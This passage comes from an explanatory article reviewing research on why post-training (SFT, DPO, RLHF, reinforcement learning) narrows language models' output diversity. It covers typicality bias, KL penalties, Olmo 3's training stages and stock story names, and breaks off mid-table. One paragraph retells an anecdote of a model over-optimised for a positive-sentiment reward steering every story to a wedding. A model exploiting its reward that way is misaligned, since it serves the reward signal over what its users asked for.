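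Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every pairing of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved in each round, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. This agrees with Krea's experience that the language side can narrow the range of pictures. But these figures cover only how far the content moved, not where it ended up, so they don't establish which model introduces the lighthouses. The generators were also closely related, which would make the choice of generator seem to matter less.

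Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". That is plausible, but the study did not vary the training data. The instructions may also have contributed. They required the describing model to use "vivid, artistic terms" every time, and a hundred rounds of vivid description could turn an ordinary coast into a stormy one. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people who pass stories or drawings along a chain also drift towards familiar forms. Running the same 100 prompts through chains of human describers and illustrators would show whether the models' range is narrower than people's.

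## Which training stage narrows a model's output

A loop between two finished models can show that their output is narrow, but not which training stage narrowed it. Text models allow a more direct test because some developers have released the versions saved after each stage. The first reports of narrowing attributed it to RLHF. Later evidence points at least as strongly to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before RLHF.

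### A collapse without RLHF

Language-model researchers borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on an older type of image generator. The term spread largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared GPT-3's base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, which was that the question has no single answer. It often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely.

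Requests for a random whole number between 0 and 100 gave a similar result. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70% depending on the wording. These numbers have no prestige, and apart from 42, the model's ranking seemed unrelated to davinci's. Post-training had apparently done more than strengthen existing preferences. Text-davinci-002 was probably not trained from davinci, but janus found no apparent relation with the more likely starting model either.

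Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense rather than sensible alternatives. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of a reply and let the model continue from there. The model usually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus later added a correction, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from March 2023, says OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. This was a form of supervised fine-tuning, since the model only imitated the samples. Raters' preferences can therefore reach a model through the choice of samples, before any preference tuning.

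The follow-up reports more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. But optimising for a reward can also narrow a model's stories to one scene. *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an RLHF pioneer who had worked at OpenAI. His team accidentally optimised a model too strongly for a positive-sentiment reward, and every story it continued then arrived at a wedding party. At least once, the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is a second-hand account of an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

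### Imitation against reward

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT and RLHF under controlled conditions. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and RLHF then used about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. The RLHF summaries were much more alike than the SFT summaries, both in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often the outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the RLHF summaries, so the loss of variety came with a gain in quality.

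RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To test whether the reward model alone was responsible, the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries without further training. By the first two measures, the chosen summaries varied at least as much from post to post as ordinary SFT output, so the optimisation itself must have contributed. A stronger KL penalty, which should have limited the loss of diversity, made summaries of the same post even more alike.

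The comparison shows what RLHF removed after SFT, but without a base model it can't show what SFT had already removed. Initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. The training data could be another reason. The SFT model had learned from a single OpenAI model's answers, whereas many people wrote the Reddit summaries. If the OpenAI model's answers had already narrowed the SFT model's output, RLHF would have had little left to remove.

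*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes variety in a model's next-token probabilities from variety among its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. This is one reason studies that use different measures can disagree about which stage narrows a model's output.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the whole training sequence because the Allen Institute released a version of Olmo 3 after every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Six came from three successive stages each of two assistants, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The other six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each version gave 16 outputs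 per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only its final answers.

The table shows how much the mean embedding distance between outputs changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety kept |
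|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning here rewards answers that software can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, rather than answers that human raters prefer, as RLHF does. It also has no KL penalty. The comparisons used in the DPO stage were machine-made too, and many paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. The table therefore shows how these training methods affected Olmo 3, but not how training on human raters' preferences would have affected it.

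Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct as collapsing at DPO. Individual tasks give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Open-ended instructions | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| Contested values | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
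| Predicting what code does | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| School mathematics | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

Even in Instruct, SFT accounts for more of the loss of diversity than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks. DPO reduces diversity most on news summaries, harder mathematics, reading code and a test of common misconceptions. On the tasks most like an open request for a story or an opinion, most of the loss in both assistants occurred by the end of SFT.

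The outputs converged in meaning but not in wording. For Think's stories, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

These studies measure the variety of a model's answers, not their prestige. None of the 15 tasks involves naming a favourite book or film, and a model that recommended the same forgotten novel 16 times would score as low as one that always chose *To Kill a Mockingbird*. One training stage may narrow the output while a different one determines which answers remain.

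### How much the data explain

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training in the same order but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the difference more to the composition of the data than to the training method. Think's SFT examples all came from two related models, whereas Instruct's 2.2 million came from more sources, including three GPT models, and left more variety for DPO to remove. In Think, the preferred and rejected answers probably both resembled what the model already produced, so DPO would have had little to change.

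The comparison has a serious confound, because Instruct's developers started from Think after SFT, not from the base model. At that point, 38% of the base model's variety remained, and training on the Instruct examples raised the figure to 62%. The −38 in the table therefore combines a 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. Nobody knows what the Instruct examples would have done to a fresh base model. The recovery shows that SFT can widen a model's range as well as narrow it, though not on every task. On WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, the share fell further, from 48% to 39%.

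The number of sources is only one possible explanation, because the two sets of examples also differ in other ways. Instruct's set leaves out the reasoning and includes practice at calling other software. Both assistants ended up with about the same variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. They expect that raising this level would require changing the training method.

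RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much, though most RL-Zero models also improved little. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model barely changed by training will keep most of its variety. The version that software rewarded for following format instructions is a better example. It met all the requirements of 60% of such prompts, up from 45% for the base model, and its outputs on that test became more varied.

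*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of the data. The researchers fine-tuned some Qwen3 models on worked solutions that resembled each other and others on more diverse solutions, then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 answers to each of 3,822 reasoning questions and measured what share of two-word sequences the correct answers had in common. Correct answers from the models trained on diverse solutions varied more in wording, so this effect of the SFT data survived reinforcement learning. The measure doesn't show whether the models also reasoned in more varied ways.

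Excessive SFT can also narrow a model's output before any reward is involved. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares saved versions of a mathematics model by their average token entropy, which is zero when a model gives all the probability to a single token at every step. Entropy was 0.184 after moderate SFT but only 0.024 after excessive SFT, when the model fitted its examples almost perfectly. First-attempt accuracy barely rose, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the benefit of extra attempts fell from 15.3 points to 11.2.

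Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's outputs are so similar because it reasons before answering. They made it answer immediately and report that variety didn't recover on any task, but their detailed results contradict this for summaries. The distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the share of summaries that a judging model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries.

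### Losing errors and losing alternatives

A model's output becomes less varied as it makes fewer mistakes, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss of variety from the loss of good alternatives by measuring the distance among all 16 outputs, then among the correct ones alone. If, for example, the distance falls by 0.30 among all outputs between the base model and the assistant, and by 0.15 among the correct ones, then half of the loss is a real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

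Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on format instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The 38% is uncertain because the averages in the paper's own results imply 62% to 65%. The two distances used to calculate these shares may cover different prompts, since the second requires at least two correct answers. Even with this uncertainty, post-training removed mostly errors on the second programming set and mostly correct alternatives on format instructions.

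Repeated attempts help less once a model's answers vary less. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think was already right 93% of the time, and the same method added only 0.4 points. Think is clearly better for someone who wants one correct answer, but asking it again is unlikely to produce a different approach.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't separate good alternatives from bad ones. Post-training reduced the effective number of different stories among 16 from 6.9 to 2.6 and the embedding distance by 63%. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, rated both assistants' stories above the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. Most of the gain in quality occurred by the end of SFT, when the win rates were already 93% for Instruct and 97% for Think.

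The win rate doesn't show that better stories have to be more alike. The judge compared one story from each model, so the similarity among the assistant's 16 stories couldn't affect the result. The base model is also easy to beat because it may stray from the request, and some of its variety is probably of no value to readers. But a reader who asks for several story ideas would notice that the assistant's are alike.

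On questions about contested values, the missing alternatives may be opinions. The embedding distance between Think's answers to these questions fell by 78%, but the answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency.

### Similar answers from different companies

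If SFT examples often come from other models, narrow defaults could spread from one developer to another. Jiang and colleagues looked for similarities across developers using 100 open-ended prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

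The bottom of that range is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers to one prompt that express different ideas, so it could reflect little more than a shared topic and style. The top of the range, 0.82, is harder to explain that way.

Labelling answers by their content gives stronger evidence that models share a favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined metaphors about time from 43 openly released models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Of these metaphors, 90.2% compared time to a river, compared with 80.5% in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of commercial models. Only 3.3% used weaving, which Jiang and colleagues had described as the second cluster. But time is an unusually favourable example, because it produced the least varied answers within individual models among twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, including love, travel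 and the internet.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output, but tested neither explanation. The second is possible, since Olmo 3's SFT examples came from Chinese models in one case and partly from OpenAI's models in the other. Shared pretraining text could also explain the river. Testing the base models behind these assistants would help distinguish the two explanations.

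The same project collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each item. People often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. Reward models and judging models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. In training, a reward model that fails to capture this disagreement may favour one answer when several would satisfy different people.

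### The right amount of variety

A base model doesn't necessarily have the right amount of variety to serve as a baseline. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) instead compares models' output with the human-written material available for a task. It uses "generative monoculture" for output that is narrower than this material, as when a model writes only favourable reviews of a book that divided its readers, whether or not the book is famous. The narrowing can be useful, since the models' code was efficient more often than the human solutions were. Changing the prompts or the sampling settings did not solve the problem, and the researchers think the likely cause is post-training.

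Comparison with people can also reveal too much variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent answers to the same question match. If the options have probabilities pᵢ, the chance of a match is C = Σ pᵢ². Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio R, which is 1 when the model is as varied as people, above 1 when it is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no:

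| Answers | Yes | No | Chance of a match | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 0.58 | 1 |
| Narrow model | 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Overly varied model | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Skobelev and colleagues use this ratio to show that SFT has no built-in tendency towards sameness. Imagine training many models on separate samples of human answers. If bᵢ is the average error in the probability of option i, the expected ratio is

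1 + (V + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / C,

where V is the variation between the trained models and C is the human chance of a match. V and Σ bᵢ² can't be negative, so they push towards sameness. The last term can go either way, because it is negative when the models give too little probability to common answers. In the bottom row of the table, the errors are −0.2 and +0.2. The squared errors add 0.08, but the last term subtracts 0.16, so R falls below 1.

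The researchers then tested four small instruction-following models from Google and Alibaba. On three large social surveys, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and those below 1 mean that some models were more varied than people even after post-training. However, these models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the programming result depends on the sampling settings. The models' programs may also include bad ones, whereas the human solutions had all passed.

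## Annotators' preference for familiar text

SFT narrows a model's output, and preference tuning often narrows it further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this further narrowing happens because the annotators who compare answers mildly prefer familiar text (typicality bias), and preference tuning turns that bias into mode collapse.

The idea draws on findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. People also examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings don't show how much familiarity sways the people who label training data, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in the labels.

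### The HelpSteer test

HelpSteer is a public dataset of answers with human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their measure of typicality is the average log-probability per token that a base model gives an answer. If Δ is this average for answer 1 minus the average for answer 2, their formula is

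P(answer 1 gets the higher helpfulness rating) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)).

When α is 0, typicality makes no difference and the probability is always 50%. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with another open model, GLM 4.5. The standard errors were about 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other has about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating, up from 50%. On all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

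Matching on correctness rules out the explanation that accurate answers are both more typical and more helpful. But two correct answers can differ in how clear, complete or relevant they are, and a base model often gives a muddled answer a lower probability. Part of α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they tried to produce pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the temperature of a small model, Zephyr, from 1.0 to 1.3 made its stories much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that dried up centuries ago, and the characters then wonder why the river is missing from the map. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They rated eight pairs without knowing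 which story in each was more predictable. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories, and the researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of the pairs. Eight pairs, half of them chosen for being extreme, can't establish how common this is, but they illustrate how a rater could favour predictable text for a good reason, such as coherence.

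Length is another possible confound. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so a long answer can look more typical per token than a short one. If raters also think longer answers are more helpful, α will partly reflect that preference, because the HelpSteer regression has no term for length.

A stronger test would reword an answer to make it more or less conventional without changing its content, then ask people to choose between the versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this kind of test to study other biases. People's preferences about an isolated feature differed from those in ordinary training data, where such features often appear alongside other, uncontrolled differences.

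Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets using five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. These comparisons don't control for correctness, so some of the excess over 50% must come from better answers being more probable. Humans labelled two of the datasets, GPT-4 labelled a third, and the fourth mixes human and machine labels.

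Small models used as annotators may not share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and asked every version which of two stories was better. OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by 2 to 3 percentage points on an average pair, and the best estimates of what training added were all below 1 point. Zephyr's versions showed no clear preference. With only ten story prompts, the researchers couldn't exclude an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

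Asking a machine annotator to judge creativity instead is risky. When asked which text was "more creative", none of the trained versions reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

### How a mild bias sharpens the output

Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument starts by splitting the reward for answer y to prompt x into true quality and familiarity:

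r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here π_ref is the base model, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Preference tuning looks for the distribution π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the cost of moving away from the starting distribution.

To find the best distribution, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. If the distribution is already the best one, no such move can improve it. The quantity r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

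π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now substitute the reward from the first equation. The noise term is the same for every answer, so it cancels. The familiarity term becomes e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

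Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is also the same and cancels, so each answer's final probability is its base probability raised to the power γ and rescaled. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and the most probable answer gains at the expense of the others. The table shows four equally good answers.

| Answer | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 64% | 95% |
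| B | 30% | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 8% | 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

When γ is 3, raters can therefore make D ten times rarer even if they notice no difference in quality. The effect resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but it applies to whole answers and remains in the model when the user sets the temperature to 1.

The fitted values of α can't simply go into this formula. The HelpSteer test measured log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added token. If raters really followed the whole-answer version with α = 0.57, an extra 50 tokens averaging −1 each would lower an answer's odds by a factor of more than a trillion. Raters clearly don't behave like that. If the bias instead applies to the average over L tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(βL), which is much smaller for long answers:

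| β | γ, whole-answer version | γ, per-token version with 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 1.29 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 3.85 |

The per-token version still sharpens the distribution, but the effect is substantial only when the KL penalty is weak or the answers are short. No one has tested whether the HelpSteer estimate holds for very short answers, such as a single book title.

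The derivation also uses π_ref both as the measure of what raters find familiar and as the starting point of preference tuning. But tuning usually starts from an SFT model, so for equally good answers, the tuned model's probabilities would be proportional to π_SFT × π_base^(α/β). The raters' bias shifts the model towards answers that are likely under the base model, but the model also keeps any tendencies it learned from the SFT examples.

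### Collapse without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach a similar outcome without assuming that raters like familiar text. They compare the probabilities of two answers under the best distribution. Z cancels, which leaves

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β,

where R is the reward. The starting odds and the difference in reward determine everything.

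If two answers start with equal probability, a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but it could equally come from noise in the reward model or a slight preference for bullet points.

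If two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the starting odds stay the same for any β, so weakening the KL penalty does not help the rarer answer. The base model's frequency bias therefore remains even when raters are perfectly fair. Equal rewards are common when software does the grading, since every correct solution usually gets a reward of 1.

Take two books, one famous and one little known, that the starting model names 80% and 20% of the time:

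| Reward | β | Famous book | Little-known book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 80% | 20% |
| Little-known book scores 0.1 higher | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| Little-known book scores 0.1 higher | 0.05 | 35% | 65% |
| Little-known book scores 0.1 higher | 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| Equal quality, typicality bias with γ = 3 | – | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The two books are equally likely when β is about 0.07. As β falls further, the little-known book becomes the more likely answer, and soon almost the only one. The mechanism that GX-Chen and colleagues describe therefore concentrates a model's answers without favouring fame, whereas typicality bias always favours what was already common. They propose a correction, MARA, which changes the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally likely.

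Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward with no KL penalty unavoidably produces a degenerate distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with a penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and presents this as avoiding mode collapse. The proof still holds if an answer's probability is 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user to see that answer in practice.

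The equal-reward result describes the best possible distribution, which training may not reach. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training when the objective is reward alone. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and its reward exceeds the current average by aᵢ, then

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 40% and 20% of the time and bad answers otherwise, with rewards of 1 for good and 0 for bad. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers exceed it by 0.4. Multiplying each answer's probability by that difference gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the more common answer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the other, so the more common answer's lead grows even though the rewards are equal.

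Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. A KL penalty changes the objective and in theory pulls the odds back to their starting values, so the analysis is most relevant to training without a penalty. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models were trained without one and lost little variety, which shows that the pressure toward collapse can be weak over a real training run.

### Preference collapse

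Xiao, Li and colleagues had already described a related problem, which they call preference collapse, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that only maximises reward will always give the first. The minority preference then disappears from the output, even though the reward model recorded it accurately.

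A KL penalty softens this but brings in the starting model's biases. For two answers, the tuned model's preference is proportional to the starting model's preference multiplied by the reward model's. Suppose the starting model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the raters split 51% to 49% in its favour, and the penalty weight β is 1. The tuned model then gives the first answer 0.9 × 0.51 / (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.49), or about 90% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

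Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. Reward models' preferences were much more balanced. But an answer's probability shrinks as it gets longer, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. An opinion's total probability is the sum over all the ways of wording it, which these comparisons don't measure, so they are weak evidence that whole opinions disappear.

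The three accounts are compatible, but they attribute the problem to different causes. Removing typicality bias from the labels would bring γ down to 1 but leave the objective's other effects intact. A perfect optimiser working from biased labels would still sharpen the output. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more data would not fix either problem, because these mechanisms shape the ideal result of preference tuning and are not sampling errors.

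The researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. Zhang and colleagues want to recover the base model's variety, GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be about equally likely, and Xiao and colleagues want the output to match the raters' preferences. If a model names the famous book 80% of the time because its base model did, it meets the first goal but not the second. It meets the third only if 80% of raters preferred the famous book.

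### How much of the narrowing the bias explains

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but in their own measurements SFT reduced diversity more than preference tuning did. They measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family, at each stage of training. The diversity score, which is the mean embedding distance as a percentage, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss through DPO. Their derivation doesn't apply to SFT, which involves no comparisons between answers.

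DPO halved the variety that remained after SFT. If typicality bias were responsible, the text should also have become more predictable to a base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini scored each model family's stories with the other family's base model, which provides a rough check. The table shows how much less surprising, per token, each model's stories were than those written by its own base model.

| Family | After SFT | After DPO |
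|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Zephyr | 24.9% | 24.0% |

Nearly all the change came during SFT, and the stories became very slightly less predictable during DPO. But each family's own fully trained model scored the DPO stories as much more familiar than the SFT stories. For Zephyr, this is partly because that model had written them. DPO seems to have moved the models towards a particular style that an outside base model didn't score as especially typical. Amplified reward gaps like those GX-Chen and colleagues describe would fit this pattern better than a general preference for familiar text.

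The check is indirect. It measures typicality with a base model from another family, covers only ten prompts and doesn't involve Tulu 3. A direct test would be to score each DPO model's output with its own base model, and to repeat the training after removing the typicality effect from the labels.

### When the favourite is also prestigious

Sharpening makes the base model's most likely answer more common, whether or not that answer is critically acclaimed. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about drinking, it kept returning variants of the old pun that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. When they asked models to name a US state, the models kept giving a few familiar answers, such as California and Texas.

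When someone asks for a great novel, the base model probably already tends to name an acclaimed book. Typicality bias would make it name that book more often, without adding any preference for acclaim. The bias can't easily explain the lighthouse keeper Elias, whose name is rare in pretraining data, unless an earlier stage of training had already made him likely.

The effect on the choice of title may also be small in a long answer. If two 200-token recommendations differ only in the book they name, and a base model gives the famous title 100 times the probability of the other, their average log probabilities per token differ by only 0.023. With α = 0.57, raters would choose the famous book 50.3% of the time. Tuning would raise its odds from 100 to 1 to about 114 to 1 with β = 0.1, or about 370 to 1 with β = 0.01, so most of its advantage would still come from pretraining.

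A prestigious answer can overtake the base model's most common one if raters reward signs of prestige, such as a well-known author, a mention of a prize or a serious theme. Suppose a base model names a popular thriller 60% of the time and an equally suitable prizewinning novel 40% of the time. The table shows the novel's share after tuning with β = 0.05.

| What influences the raters | Prizewinning novel |
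|---|---|
| Nothing but quality | 40% |
| Typicality bias (γ = 3) | 23% |
| A bonus of 0.1 for prestige | 83% |
| Both | 69% |

Typicality bias works against the prizewinner here, and a small prestige bonus more than reverses the effect, but there is little evidence that raters give such a bonus. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias" in AI judges, which favour commonly known facts or idioms over text that follows the instruction more precisely. This bias could help famous works, but because they are familiar rather than because they are acclaimed. The HelpSteer test doesn't separate familiarity from acclaim either, since it measures how predictable an answer's wording is, not which works it names. Researchers could separate the two by giving raters recommendations that differ only in the title, with some books famous but not acclaimed and others acclaimed but little known.

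## Stock stories and rhymed poems

Language models tend to write stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias and poems that rhyme. Researchers can compare these with large collections of human writing, where such characters are rare and recent poems hardly ever rhyme. This suggests that training does more than strengthen what a base model already favours, because otherwise these stock features would be common in its pretraining text.

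### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno collected their stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before answering. They had another model pick out the first names, settings and occupations in each story, then looked for a small set of words that most stories share. They found eleven: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words occurs in 88.3% of the stories, mostly because "lighthouse" occurs in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%.

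Some of this overlap was guaranteed because the researchers chose the words after seeing the stories. A comparison with human writing is therefore more informative than the 88.3%. Among 272,600 stories by people on r/WritingPrompts, 0.09% contain "lighthouse" and 0.02% contain "Elias". Those writers had specific prompts. People told only to "write a story" might use the same words more often, but a five-hundredfold increase is very unlikely.

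The paper reports little difference between the models. That holds for the list as a whole but not for the names, as the rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The models' stories overlap much more in setting than in the hero's name. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names, but 56% of its stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

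### The search for a source

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, in the fiction among Olmo 3's pretraining documents, and in the 78,958 stories they found in its post-training data. The table gives rates per million words, with stories the Olmo model generated in the last column.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo's stories |
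|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The post-training stories partly explain the names. Elara is 90 times as common in them as in web fiction, and Elias 13 times. They explain much less about the setting. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in them as in web fiction, and "keeper" is rarer, yet Olmo uses "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as the stories it learned from.

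Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | Share with any of the words |
|---|---|---|
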